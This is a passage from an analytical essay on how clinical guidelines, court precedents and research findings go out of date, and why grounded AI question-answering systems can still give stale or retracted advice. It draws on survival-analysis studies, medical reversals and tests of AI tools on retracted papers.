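Shekelle and colleagues ask how many of the 37 recommendations in a heart failure guideline must be invalid before the whole guideline needs updating. They answer that this is a matter of judgement, and that a single outdated recommendation could sometimes invalidate the entire document.

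That is a sensible answer for a publisher deciding how to spend its budget, but a system that answers questions is better off giving each recommendation its own interval. When one of the 40 goes stale, the assistant can keep using the other 39. With one label for the whole file, the operator has to either discard 39 valid recommendations or keep serving the stale one.

A document can be superseded without being stale. When NICE publishes a full update, it withdraws the old guideline, but the new one may well repeat much of the old advice. An answer based on a repeated recommendation in the old copy cites a superseded document but still gives the right treatment.

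Evidence can also change while the guideline stays the same. In the summer of 2025, the bleeding study was more than a year old and the 2022 guideline was still in force. Whether the 10 mg passage was stale depends on which claim the reader takes from it. It was true until March 10, 2026 that the society recommended 10 mg, but the claim that 10 mg is safe for these patients had been in serious doubt since January 2024. The patient cares about safety, so it seems right to call the passage stale once the evidence was strong enough that a competent panel would have changed the dose, even if the society had not yet done so. Nobody can date that point exactly, because one study rarely settles a question and weighing it against the others is the panel's job. Ahmed and colleagues avoided this difficulty by choosing 50 reversals for which official sources clearly show when the old recommendation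 stopped applying. This keeps the experiment clean but leaves out the months or years when experts are still deciding.

Medical societies sometimes never agree on a recommendation. US and European cardiologists, for example, have differed over anticoagulants in acute coronary syndromes. Suppose a European society lowers its recommended dose of nelaxaban because of a new study, while an American society reads the same study and keeps 10 mg. The European guideline is newer, but it doesn't supersede the American one, because neither society is entitled to replace the other's advice. A dose is current or out of date only relative to a particular society's advice. An assistant that kept only the newer document would present an open dispute as settled. A hospital can choose which society to follow, but it should record that as its own choice and not as a fact about which guideline is out of date.

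### Chevron after *Loper Bright*

An overruled court decision should be an easy example of an out-of-date document, because courts have a hierarchy that medical societies lack. In *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), the US Supreme Court set out a two-step test for reviewing how a government agency reads a statute. A court first asked whether Congress had directly addressed the question. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the court had to accept any permissible reading by the agency, even if the judges would have read the law differently. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* on June 28, 2024, and judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means.

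Justice Elena Kagan dissented and called the decision "Hubris Squared", as the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Loper Bright Relentless Summary* (2024) notes. The old test no longer applies despite her dissent, because the majority had the authority to end it. The 1984 opinion is still online with its wording unchanged, so a grounding check would probably still pass an answer that applies its test.

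The start of the interval is harder to define. According to the official summary of *Loper Bright*, *Chevron* conflicted from the beginning with the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. By that reasoning, the test was never correct, much like a finding that a journal later retracts. But lower courts had to apply it for forty years, and a lawyer who ignored it in 2010 would have given bad advice. For legal rules, then, the useful interval is the period when the rule is binding, whether or not it was rightly decided. That period can vary by court. The Supreme Court had not deferred to an agency under *Chevron* since 2016, but lower courts still had to follow it.

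Age would have been a poor guide to which of these sources was out of date. The Court overruled a decision from 1984, relying on two older sources that still held: a statute from 1946 and *Marbury v. Madison*, from 1803.

*Loper Bright* did not overturn all of *Chevron*. In the 1984 case, the Court upheld an environmental regulation that interpreted the term "stationary source" in the Clean Air Act. *Loper Bright* leaves that holding in place, along with those of earlier cases that relied on the *Chevron* test. An operator who deletes the opinion from a legal corpus therefore loses a ruling that still stands. An operator who keeps it has to give the passages on deference an end date of June 28, 2024, and leave the Clean Air Act holding without one.

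## How fast clinical guidelines go out of date

Unlike *Chevron* deference, which the Supreme Court ended on a known date, clinical recommendations rarely have a clear end date, so researchers have to use samples to estimate how long they last. In a study of Spanish guidelines from 2008 and 2009, roughly one recommendation in five was out of date within three years. Other studies produced quite different figures, mostly because they counted different things.

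### Survival analysis on ten recommendations

Survival analysis estimates how long it takes for an event to happen. In medical research, the event is often a patient's death. Here, it is a guideline or recommendation going out of date.

Suppose a pharmacist checks ten recommendations against newer research and counts each one as outdated from the day a study appears that would change the advice. One goes out of date in its first year, one in its second and one in its third. Three are still valid after three years. The other four are also still valid, but two are only one year old and two are only two years old.

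She knows only that the four younger recommendations have lasted this long, so statisticians would call them censored. If she counts them as valid for the full three years, 7 out of 10 survive, which is probably too many. Leaving them out gives 3 out of 6 but ignores the time they did last. The usual solution is the Kaplan–Meier method, which takes the years one at a time and uses every recommendation under observation in that year.

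| Year | Valid and under observation at the start | Outdated during the year | Hazard | Share still valid at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 1/10 = 10% | 90% |
| 2 | 7 | 1 | 1/7 = 14% | 90% × 6/7 = 77% |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 1/4 = 25% | 77% × 3/4 = 58% |

The hazard is the rate at which items that are still valid become outdated. If *n* recommendations are valid and under observation at the start of year *i*, and *d* of them go out of date during it, the share still valid after *t* years is

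$$S(t) = \prod_{i=1}^{t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right).$$

A graph of *S(t)* is a survival curve. It starts at 100% and steps down with each event. The median lifespan is the time when it reaches 50%.

The method assumes that censored items would have gone out of date at the same rate as the others, which could be wrong if, for example, the newest guidelines cover the fastest-moving topics. Small samples also make the hazard unreliable. In the example, it rises from 10% to 25% only because one recommendation went out of date each year while the group shrank.

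### Whole guidelines

The first estimate came from Shekelle, Ortiz and colleagues (2001), in *Validity of the agency for healthcare research and quality clinical practice guidelines*. They examined 17 guidelines from this US government agency that were still in circulation. They surveyed the 170 members of the original panels, 71% of whom replied, and searched the literature up to March 2000. Seven guidelines needed a major update, six needed a minor one, three were still valid, and they could reach no conclusion about one.

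According to the medical magazine OBG Management (2002), an update was major if new evidence called at least one of the principal recommendations into question. An update was minor if the principal recommendations held but others needed changing or refining.

Shekelle and colleagues used survival analysis to estimate that half the guidelines were outdated after 5.8 years (95% confidence interval 5.0 to 6.6) and that 90% were still valid after 3.6 years (2.6 to 4.6). They advised publishers to reassess guidelines every three years. According to *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development*, they based this advice on the lower end of the interval for the 90% estimate. The three-year rule is therefore a cautious guess at when one guideline in ten will be outdated, and is of little use for judging how long a typical guideline lasts.

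Alderson, Alderson and Tan (2012), all NICE staff, found something similar in Britain in *Survival Analysis of the Life-Span of NICE Clinical Practice Guidelines*. They estimated that about 86% of NICE guidelines were still up to date three years after publication and that the median lifespan was 60 months (51 to 69). They seem to have counted a guideline's lifespan as over when it was judged to need updating, since they expected about 14% to be judged that way at a three-year review.

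Alderson and colleagues drew nearly the opposite conclusion to Shekelle's. Because most guidelines were still up to date at three years, they suggested that NICE schedule routine reviews less often and let stakeholders trigger early ones. In the 2014 journal version of their study, they stress the need to detect the minority that go out of date quickly. This is a sensible way to spend a review budget, but it leaves a risk for a hospital whose assistant quotes the outdated 14% as confidently as the rest.

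### Single recommendations

The Spanish study is more useful here because question-answering systems usually quote a recommendation, not a whole guideline. The researchers drew a random sample of 113 of the 249 recommendations in four guidelines from Spain's national programme. The guidelines covered depression in adults, prostate cancer, the prevention of further strokes, and obesity in children and adolescents.

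They then repeated the guidelines' literature searches for the years since. Their protocol, *Strategies to assess the validity of recommendations*, defined the event as finding a "key reference", a study that could trigger an update. They measured the time from the guideline's original literature search until the first key reference appeared. If they found none, they censored the recommendation at the date of the new search.

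The work took 43 people about 1,170 hours. They retrieved 39,136 references, of which 69 turned out to be key, and these affected 25 of the 113 recommendations. The survival curve gives the share still valid after each year, and the hazard follows from it. In the second year, for example, the share fell from 92.0% to 85.7%, so the hazard was

$$\frac{92.0 - 85.7}{92.0} \approx 6.8\%.$$

| Years since the literature search | Share still valid | Hazard during the year |
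|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.0% | 8.0% |
| 2 | 85.7% | 6.8% |
| 3 | 81.3% | 5.1% |
| 4 | 77.8% | 4.3% |

These figures are less precise than their decimals suggest. Two clinical experts and a methodologist assessed the references, and the experts often disagreed with the methodologist about which were key. They settled their disagreements by discussion, but another team could well have counted 15 outdated recommendations, or 35. The researchers also searched only for randomised trials and systematic reviews, so they would have missed a recommendation that went out of date because of a safety alert or a change in price. Experts surveyed before the search thought that new evidence warranted updating 68 of the 249 recommendations. That is 27%, which is fairly close to the 22% in the sample, though the survey is only a rough check.

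Neuman, Goldstein and colleagues (2014) compared successive editions of 11 US cardiology guidelines, the older ones published between 1998 and 2007 and the newer between 2006 and 2013. They looked only at class I recommendations, the strongest grade, which covers what doctors should do. Of 619 such recommendations, the next edition kept 80.0%, downgraded or reversed 9.2%, and omitted 10.8%. These percentages measure change per edition instead of per year, so they don't give a hazard.

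A panel may omit a recommendation that is still correct because every cardiologist now follows it or because another guideline covers it. The share of recommendations that the panels changed their minds about is therefore somewhere between 9% and 20%. The share of recommendations kept ranged from 15% to 94% across guidelines, although the lowest figure has a confidence interval of 2% to 45%.

Recommendations with better evidence were kept more often. The evidence rating was available for 448 of the 619 recommendations, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Study Assesses Strength of Clinical Practice Guidelines Over Time* (2014). The next edition kept 90.5% of those backed by several randomised trials, 81.0% of those backed by one trial or observational data, and 73.7% of those based on expert opinion.

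After accounting for differences between guidelines, Neuman and colleagues found that the odds of a recommendation being downgraded, reversed or dropped were about three times higher if it was based on opinion than if it was backed by several trials. The odds were about three and a half times higher if it was based on one trial or observational data, and it is uncertain whether these recommendations lasted any better than those based on opinion. NEJM's *Poor Retention of Guideline Recommendations* (2014) reports that even among recommendations backed by several trials, panels downgraded or reversed 3.8% and dropped 5.7%.

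Few cardiology recommendations have that much support. In *Coevolutionary analysis of evidence and recommendations in STEMI clinical practice guidelines*, Borges do Nascimento, Lopes and colleagues examined 2,139 recommendations on treating a severe type of heart attack, from 26 guidelines published between 1990 and 2023. High-quality evidence supported only 17.7% of them. *Rigour of development of European Society of Cardiology, American College of Cardiology* reports that in guidelines from 2013 to 2024, the top evidence level covers just 3% to 9% of recommendations in some areas, such as heart rhythm disorders. If Neuman's pattern still holds, most current cardiology advice is in the less durable groups.

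### What a falling hazard could mean

In the Spanish figures, the share of recommendations that were out of date rose from 8% after one year to 22% after four. The hazard fell by nearly half over the four years, but it measures only how fast still-valid recommendations go out of date, so its fall doesn't make an old guideline safer to quote than a new one.

One plausible explanation is that some recommendations are more likely to go out of date than others. Suppose a quarter of them each have a constant 30% chance of going out of date every year, and the rest have a constant 1% chance. The high-risk recommendations tend to go out of date early, so they make up a shrinking share of those still valid, and the overall hazard falls from about 8% in the first year to 7%, 5% and 4% in the next three. This matches the Spanish pattern almost exactly, although many other mixtures would fit too.

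The study found some evidence of such differences. Of the 25 outdated recommendations, 18 concerned questions with more new studies than the median. However, the survival curves for questions with many new studies and those with few did not differ significantly.

Timing may also contribute, because some trials are already under way when a panel searches the literature, and their results come out within a year or two. A burst of relevant evidence would then appear soon after the search, even if researchers kept starting new trials at a steady rate.

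The decline could also be chance. The percentages correspond to roughly nine, seven, five and four recommendations going out of date in successive years. If about 6% of those still current had gone out of date each year, the counts would have been about seven, six, six and six. Chance could easily produce a difference that small in a sample of 113.

An operator who wants to project the rates forward needs to know which explanation is right. After ten years, about 54% of the recommendations would still be valid with a constant 6% hazard, compared with about 69% with the mixture of fragile and sturdy ones. The Spanish researchers followed the recommendations for only about four years, so we can't tell from their data which one is correct.

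### Why the studies disagree

The studies of whole guidelines imply that a guideline that is still current becomes more likely to go out of date as it ages. The average yearly rates below are calculated from the published survival estimates.

| Study | Earlier period | Later period |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish recommendations | 8% in year 1 | 4% in year 4 |
| Shekelle and colleagues, 17 US guidelines | 3% a year up to 3.6 years | 23% a year from 3.6 to 5.8 years |
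| Alderson and colleagues, NICE guidelines | 5% a year up to 3 years | 24% a year from 3 to 5 years |

Much of this contrast probably comes from the unit of analysis. If experts call a guideline outdated only when several of its recommendations, or one important one, are out of date, most guidelines will count as current for the first few years, and then many will become outdated within a short time. NICE's schedule may exaggerate this effect, because staff normally assessed a guideline three years after publication and were less likely to declare it outdated before then.

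Under a stricter standard, where one outdated recommendation is enough to fail a guideline, all four guidelines in the Spanish sample would fail, even though 78% of the recommendations were still valid. *Efficiency of pragmatic search strategies to update clinical guidelines recommendations* lists three outdated recommendations in the guideline on depression, eight in the one on childhood obesity, and seven each in those on prostate cancer and stroke.

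A recommendation's measured lifespan depends just as much on which event is taken to end it. The fictional nelaxaban recommendation, issued in June 2022, lasted 19 months if it ended with the bleeding study of January 2024, and 45 months if it ended with the society's revision in March 2026. The 26-month difference is the source delay. Real guidelines show a similar gap. NICE guidelines had a median lifespan of five years before someone judged that they needed updating, but among nine that NICE did update, the median time between versions was 7.2 years, as *Updated recommendations* reports. The nine are a small and selective group, so the extra two years are only a rough indication of the delay.

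Some recommendations stay in guidelines for much longer despite evidence against them. *Positive single-center randomized trials and subsequent multicenter randomized trials in critically ill* follows treatments that looked good in a trial at one hospital and were then tested in larger trials at several. Guidelines had recommended or suggested seven of these treatments based on the first trial. They no longer support two of them but still suggest the other five, although the larger trials found no clear effect on deaths. A panel might have other reasons to keep those five, but a researcher who counted only revisions would record them all as current, even if the new evidence had made them outdated.

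Beta-blockers, drugs that slow the heart, are a similar case. Guidelines gave them a class I recommendation for all patients after a heart attack, based on trials that predate modern stents and statins. That recommendation stayed largely unchanged for decades while other heart attack treatment changed, according to *Beta-blockers after myocardial infarction with preserved or mildly reduced ejection fraction*. Guideline committees have only recently begun to question long-term use in patients whose hearts still pump well. A comparison of guideline editions, like Neuman's, would have counted the recommendation as retained throughout, so retention is weak evidence that advice is still right.

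Many guidelines are never revised. *Finding a needle in a haystack* collected guidelines on psychological care for cancer patients, and the most common reason for excluding one was that nobody had updated it in ten years.

The studies also started counting at different points: Alderson and colleagues at publication, the Spanish researchers at the literature search. In the German study of patient leaflets, the median time from a guideline's literature search to its publication was 25 months. At the Spanish rates, about 14% of the recommendations in a guideline with that delay would already be out of date on publication day, unless the panel had kept watching for new trials while it wrote.

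Guidelines go out of date faster in some fields than in others. McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues (2024) found in *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations* that NICE's COVID-19 recommendations had a median lifespan of only 739 days. In the Spanish study, neither the topic nor the strength of a recommendation made a detectable difference, but with 25 outdated recommendations across four guidelines, the study could have detected only a very large one.

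### Nine months of *BMJ Best Practice*

Apart from the COVID-19 figure, these survival estimates come from guidelines more than a decade old, and medicine may change faster today. The American College of Cardiology's *New in Clinical Guidance* (2026) lists 17 new clinical documents planned and reports no significant sign that the flow of new evidence is slowing, though the latter is a general impression, not a measurement.

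*Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) provides a more recent count. To find examples of changed advice for testing AI models, the researchers compared the December 2025 and September 2026 versions of the US edition of *BMJ Best Practice*, a reference work for doctors with one article per topic. The publisher had revised 283 topics in those nine months and made substantive clinical changes to 140 of them.

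The study used 354 US monographs. Bergamaschi and colleagues' description of the corpus suggests that it includes all 283 revised topics, though they do not say so outright. If it does, the publisher revised 80% of the topics in nine months and changed the clinical advice in 40%. Otherwise, the count shows only that about half of the revised topics had substantive changes.

A Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, identified substantive changes, such as those to drugs, doses, tests and treatment thresholds, and ignored rewording and new formatting. In a separate step, an AI auditor kept a change only if a doctor following the new edition would make a different decision from one following the old. Specialist clinicians did not individually audit the resulting test cases, so the figure of 140 could be somewhat too high or too low.

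One of the changes concerns mildly raised blood pressure. The old advice was to prescribe medication only if the patient's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease was at least 10%. A 2025 US guideline lowered the threshold to 7.5% and introduced a new risk calculator. A 57-year-old man with a risk of 8.4% would have received only lifestyle advice under the old rule, but should now get a drug as well. The December 2025 edition apparently still had the old threshold, even though the reference work summarises the guideline and is updated frequently.

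The 40% change in nine months is compatible with the Spanish 8% in a year because a monograph counts as changed if any one of its recommendations changes. At a constant rate, 40% in nine months is about 49% in a year. A monograph with 11 recommendations, each with an independent 6% chance of changing in a year, would also have a 49% chance of at least one change. Most monographs probably contain more than 11 recommendations, so an even lower rate for each would give the same result.

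Both ways of counting are useful to an operator. A hospital that loaded the December 2025 edition and never replaced it would probably have had some superseded advice on about 40% of its topics by September 2026, though most of the individual statements in those topics would still have been current. How many of its documents are out of date also depends on their ages, which usually vary within a corpus.

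### Outdated advice and harm to patients

None of these studies followed patients, so they can't show how often outdated advice harms them. Most of it is probably less dangerous than the nelaxaban dose. In the Spanish study, two thirds of the key references changed the quality of the evidence behind a recommendation. The researchers report a change in the direction of the advice for only one recommendation, on drug treatment for depression. Many of the other 24 may have needed a different strength or a more precise description of the patients, and a doctor who followed the old version might have treated most people much the same way.

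Neuman's category of downgraded recommendations has the same ambiguity, because the 9.2% includes both weakened and reversed recommendations. If a panel only changed "should" to "is reasonable", an assistant that quotes the old wording overstates the case for a treatment that is still acceptable. If the panel decided that the treatment does more harm than good, the assistant recommends something dangerous.

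To estimate the harm, researchers would need to know which outdated recommendations doctors look up, how often they act on them without checking elsewhere, and how much worse the old treatment is than the new one. A survival curve counts every outdated recommendation equally, but the man with mildly raised blood pressure misses out on a modest reduction in his risk over ten years, while the patient on nelaxaban takes twice the recommended dose and could bleed within weeks.

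## How fast research findings are overturned or retracted

Many corpora hold research papers and reviews as well as guidelines. Quoted figures for the "half-life" of medical knowledge range from about three years to 45 because they measure three different things: how long people go on citing papers, how long experts still judge a paper's conclusion to be true, and how long a review still covers the important evidence. The citation figure is the easiest to find, but it doesn't measure whether findings are still true.

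### How long people cite a paper

Burton and Kebler (1960), in *The “half-life” of some scientific and technical literatures*, considered whether scientific literature becomes obsolete in a way similar to radioactive decay, where the half-life is the time in which half of a substance's atoms decay. They hoped to help libraries plan their collections. A librarian needs to know how long readers will want a journal, whether or not its articles are right.

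According to Line (1970), in *The 'half-life' of periodical literature*, "half-life" usually means the time during which half of the literature now in use was published. Clarivate calculates it for individual journals (*Cited Half-Life*). If a journal's cited half-life is 4.6 years, half of the citations it received in a given year went to articles from the last 4.6 years.

The cited half-life doesn't measure whether articles are correct. Davis and Cochran (2015), in *Cited Half-Life of the Journal Literature*, point out that researchers may stop citing a finding because everyone has accepted it and it no longer needs a reference. Researchers can also cite a false paper for decades, sometimes to refute it. The half-life also tends to fall when a field grows, because there are more new papers to cite, even if all the old ones are still correct.

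A journal's cited half-life is the median age of its articles that were cited in a given year. Davis and Cochran found that it averaged 6.5 years across 13,455 journals between 1997 and 2013, rising by about seven weeks every year. For journals on the liver and digestive system, it was 5.8 years. Cited half-life doesn't measure how long findings remain true. When liver specialists judged whether old conclusions in their field were still true, they arrived at a half-life of 45 years.

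Burton and Kebler themselves doubted the term "half-life". According to *Unfounded attribution of the "half-life" index-number of literature obsolescence* (Száva-Kováts, 2002), they allowed the idea only "some validity" and argued that literature and radioactive atoms age in essentially different ways. A year after raising these doubts, Burton proposed "median age" instead.

Some research on guidelines also confuses the half-life of literature with how long its findings stay valid. In *Analysis of the Status of Chinese clinical practice guidelines development*, Zheng, Cui and colleagues (2012) argue for regular updating partly because documents in biology and medicine have a half-life of three years by the Burton–Kebler equation. They also cite the three-year rule for reassessing guidelines, which does concern validity, but the two numbers match only by coincidence.

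### How long conclusions stay true

The 45-year figure comes from Poynard, Munteanu and colleagues (2002), in *Truth Survival in Clinical Research*. They collected 474 articles on cirrhosis or hepatitis in adults, published between 1945 and 1999, most of them in the *Lancet* or *Gastroenterology*. From each abstract they copied the conclusion that seemed to best summarise the findings. Six liver specialists then classified each conclusion as still true, obsolete but not false, or false, without knowing its date, authors or journal. In 2000 the panel considered 60% of the conclusions true, 19% obsolete and 21% false.

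In randomised trials, 68% of negative conclusions survived for 50 years, compared with 14% of positive ones. This makes sense because a useless treatment rarely starts to work, while a useful one can become obsolete when a better drug arrives.

Surprisingly, conclusions from meta-analyses, which pool the results of several trials, did worse than those from single studies. Only 57% survived for 20 years, against 87% for studies that hadn't randomised their patients. Part of the gap may come from how the researchers dated failures. They treated every failed conclusion as having lasted until 2000, so one from 1950 that doctors rejected in 1955 counted as surviving for 50 years. All the meta-analyses dated from 1980 or later, so their failed conclusions could count as surviving for 20 years at most.

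Poynard, Thabut and colleagues accepted in *Hirsch Index and Truth Survival in Clinical Research* (2010) that the original dating could overstate survival. They estimated the year in which each conclusion actually failed and still got a half-life of 45 years, with 85% of conclusions surviving at 20 years and 52% at 40. They also report that the factors linked to survival stayed the same, so the dating probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

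The 2010 paper also updated the verdicts to 2009. Of the 285 conclusions judged true in 2000, only three were now judged obsolete or false. That is suspiciously few, since about 20 should have failed by then even at the slow rate of the curve's first 20 years. The panel started from the earlier verdicts and changed one only if at least three of its five members wanted to, which probably made it too reluctant to revise them.

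The Rheumatologist's *Scientometrics & the Study of Being Wrong* gives a similar figure for surgery, from a 1997 study by John Hall and Cameron Platell of abstracts from a surgical journal between 1935 and 1994. They estimated that 0.75% of the truth disappeared each year and that its half-life was 45 years. At that rate, only about a third of the statements would be lost in 45 years, so the two numbers are consistent only if some of the statements were false to begin with.

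The 45-year figure doesn't apply to clinical advice, which goes out of date faster. In the Spanish guidelines, 22% of recommendations went out of date in four years, while only 15% of the liver conclusions failed in 20 years. If a trial shows that one drug works better than a placebo, that conclusion stays true after a second drug turns out to work even better, but a guideline that recommends the first drug is then out of date.

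### How long reviews stay complete

A single new trial can leave a systematic review incomplete without contradicting it. Shojania, Sampson and colleagues (2007), in *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?*, estimated how soon such gaps matter. They took 100 reviews published between 1995 and 2005 from ACP Journal Club, which selects clinically important research for doctors. Each review pooled trials of a specific drug, device or procedure.

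The researchers then looked for two kinds of signals that a review needed updating. Numerical signals occurred when newer trials changed the statistical significance of a main result or of an effect on deaths, or changed the size of the effect by at least half. The other signals were new harms, new caveats that would affect a doctor's decision, and substantially different accounts of how well the treatment worked.

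In a study of 100 literature reviews, 57 showed signs of being out of date. The median time from publication to the first sign was 5.5 years (95% confidence interval 4.6 to 7.6), but 23% of the reviews showed one within two years. Much of this early ageing reflects the delay before publication, because only 11% showed a sign within two years of the end of the literature search. Reviews on heart and circulatory disease went out of date at 2.7 times the rate of the others.

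A review with a signal may still be right. A small change in the numbers can make a result lose statistical significance, and a doctor might still make the same choice. *Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence* followed 682 reviews published in 2010 in the Cochrane Database, a large collection of systematic reviews. By June 2017, 43% had been updated. Among the 204 updated reviews that pooled results for a main outcome, the conclusion changed in only eight.

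The Cochrane figure probably understates the problem, because it leaves out reviews that nobody updated. In 111 of the 204 updates, the main analysis also gained no new trials, so little could have changed the conclusion. The reviews in ACP Journal Club may have covered more active fields. An operator can reasonably assume that half of such prominent reviews lack something important after 5.5 years, but far fewer than half will have reached the wrong conclusion.

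Reviews become incomplete sooner in fields where researchers publish a great deal. *Systematic online living evidence summaries* cites a suggested median time of just under three years for such fields. It also describes a review of animal models of nerve pain, for which a repeat search after three years found 11,000 new publications to screen.

### Established practices that fail a later trial

Stroke guidelines used to recommend thigh-length compression stockings to prevent blood clots in the legs. In a trial of about 2,500 stroke patients, clots formed in 10% of those who wore the stockings and 10.5% of those who didn't, and the stockings caused more complications. Researchers call it a medical reversal when a trial finds an established practice no better than a simpler or older alternative.

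*A decade of reversal* (Prasad and colleagues, 2013) reviewed all 2,044 original articles that one leading medical journal published between 2001 and 2010. Of these, 363 tested an established practice. The practice failed in 146 of them (40%) and held up in 138 (38%). The other 79 were inconclusive.

*A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) includes the stockings as an example. It covered *JAMA* and the *Lancet* from 2003 to 2017, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* from 2011 to 2017, and found 396 reversals among 3,017 randomised trials, or 13%. But 1,373 of those trials tested new practices, which can't be reversed. Among the 1,644 trials of established practices, 24% were reversals.

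*The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* did the same for leading cancer journals and got a lower figure again.

| Sample | Trials or studies of established practices | Reversals | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One general medical journal, 2001–2010 | 363 | 146 | 40% |
| Three general medical journals, 2003–2017 | 1,644 | 396 | 24% |
| Leading cancer journals, 2009–2018 | 495 | 64 | 13% |

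Herrera-Perez and colleagues used fairly loose definitions. They counted a practice as established if guidelines included it or if they could show any use outside a trial, so their list includes wearable fitness trackers for weight loss. It also includes two separate trials of bypass surgery on a beating heart, so 396 is a count of trials, not distinct practices. Systematic reviews confirmed 209 of the reversals. The rest had an inconclusive review or none.

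The 40% can't be taken as the share of medical practice that is wrong, because researchers don't choose practices to test at random. They usually run a trial because they have doubts, and an ethics committee is unlikely to let them withhold a treatment that everyone has good reason to trust. For example, no one would run a trial that withheld insulin from people with type 1 diabetes. Editors of leading journals may also prefer a trial that overturns common practice to one that confirms it.

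Suppose researchers have tested a share *f* of all practices and reversed a share *r*<sub>tested</sub> of those. If a share *r*<sub>untested</sub> of the others would also fail a trial, the overall share is

$$r = f\,r_{\text{tested}} + (1-f)\,r_{\text{untested}}.$$

If researchers have tested 10% of practices and reversed 40% of those, then *r* is 8.5% if 5% of the untested practices would fail, and 4% if none would. Studies of reversals don't measure *r*<sub>untested</sub>, the failure rate among untested practices. It could even be higher than the tested rate in neglected areas of medicine, where poor practices survive because nobody pays for a trial.

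These percentages also don't show how long a practice lasted before it failed, so an operator can't convert them into a yearly hazard rate.

Reversals seem much rarer when counted from guidelines. *Recommendation Reversals in Gastroenterology Clinical Practice Guidelines* examined 129 guidelines from 1990 to 2019 and found only 11 reversals. It counted a reversal only when the same society advised against something it had earlier recommended and offered no replacement test or treatment. Replacing an old drug with a better one didn't count, although an assistant that still recommended the old drug would be out of date.

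### Why a summary of a retracted paper is grounded

Retraction should be the simplest case, because the journal formally announces that it has withdrawn the paper. But people and archives still have copies, and other documents still repeat its findings.

Suppose the hospital's corpus also contains a 2023 paper reporting that nelaxaban halves the number of migraines. In May 2026 the journal retracts it because the lead author invented most of the patients, but the hospital's copy stays the same. In September a doctor asks whether nelaxaban prevents migraines, and the assistant answers that it halved the number of attacks in a randomised trial.

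As with the old dose, every part of this answer passes the grounding check, because the retraction did not change the paper's text. A more detailed summary would also pass, and would repeat more of the invented results.

A retraction doesn't always show that the finding is false. *Nature* retracted a paper on superconductivity near room temperature, citing its inaccurate account of the materials, measurements and data processing. Such a material might still exist, but the paper is no longer good evidence for one.

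### Tests of AI tools on retracted papers

A model might recognise a retracted paper from its training, or a tool might look up the paper's status online. In an early test in 2025, Mike Thelwall of the University of Sheffield and colleagues asked ChatGPT to evaluate, 30 times each, 217 articles that journals had retracted or that had drawn serious public concerns. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* reports that none of the 6,510 responses mentioned the retractions or concerns. The researchers didn't ask directly about retraction, so ChatGPT may have had information about some of the cases and left it out.

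The same article describes a more direct test, in which Konradin Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 papers. The list included 50 retracted and 50 intact papers by the German researcher Joachim Boldt, who has more retractions than anyone else. On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also wrongly labelled almost 18% of Boldt's intact papers as retracted, compared with about 4.5% of papers by other people named J. Boldt. The chatbots seem to have relied partly on the author's reputation.

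Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine free tools between June and September 2025. They used 15 retracted articles, the ten most cited and the five most recently retracted at the time. For each article, they asked each tool for an overview of the topic, a list of relevant papers and a summary of the article, then asked whether the journal had retracted it and why. A tool handled an article correctly only if it got all five answers right. Mentioning the article without a warning counted as an error, as did calling it merely "controversial".

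ChatGPT 5 got the most articles fully correct, 8 of 15, followed by Claude with 7. SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, which are made specifically for research, got none. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that such tools may search fixed databases that their makers don't regularly update with retractions.

With 15 articles, a score of 8 could reflect a true success rate from about 30% to 75%, so the ranking of the general chatbots means little. The failure of all three research tools is harder to attribute to chance, but the scoring was strict. In the topic overviews, ScienceOS and Consensus cited a retracted article without warning in 6 of 15 cases, the same as Claude. They must have failed on the other articles in the later questions. A tool also got credit in the overviews for leaving an article out, even if it had failed to find it.

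The researchers used free versions, and companies have since replaced many of the models. Paid or newer tools that search the web may do considerably better. But the ten most cited retracted papers include some of the best-known scandals in medicine, such as Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper linking a vaccine to autism, and an obscure retraction is probably harder to recognise.

*Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) describes a setup closer to that of a hospital assistant that can read only its own corpus. Thelwall gave three open models, running offline, the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted articles and asked whether each had been retracted. All the articles had attracted a lot of public attention and had been retracted at least nine months before the models' training cutoffs. OpenAI's GPT OSS wrongly answered no for 82% of them,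 Google's Gemma 3 for 84% and DeepSeek R1 for 88%.

The models had some information about retractions, since all three correctly identified the same 14 retracted articles, when chance would have produced an overlap of less than one. In a comparison set of about 34,000 articles, they made only 55 false claims of retraction from the full texts. But even when they were right about a retraction, the details they gave were usually wrong.

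When the models answered no, they often explained that the supplied text gave no indication of a retraction. Thelwall had asked about the article's status, but they judged it by the article's wording. Models in a RAG system are instructed to do roughly the same thing, since they are told to rely on the supplied text. If the hospital's assistant did remember that the migraine paper was retracted and said so, the grounding check would find no support for the warning in the corpus.

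Having a model look for flaws in a paper is no substitute for checking whether the paper has been retracted. When Thelwall asked the same models whether ordinary published articles contained clear errors of method, Gemma 3 flagged at least 97% of the articles it assessed in every journal, so its warnings can't help anyone find the retracted ones.

The models did much better when the text said that the paper had been retracted. The comparison set accidentally included three retracted articles whose titles began with "RETRACTED:", and the models, given the full texts, recognised them as retracted in eight of nine attempts. A hospital that downloaded such a paper after its retraction would therefore have a useful label, as long as the title stayed attached to each passage. A copy downloaded before the retraction would lack the label unless someone checked the paper's status again.

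## How obsolescence rates turn into wrong answers that pass the check

A simple model based on the rate at which clinical recommendations go out of date gives a rough estimate of how many wrong answers a hospital's assistant still delivers after a grounding check. The model is only an illustration, because some of its inputs are guesses and several of its assumptions fail in practice. Some of these failures make the estimate too high, and others make it too low.

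### From a hazard to a stale share

Suppose recommendations go out of date at a constant hazard *h*. The probability that one is still valid at age *a* is then

$$S(a) = e^{-ha}.$$

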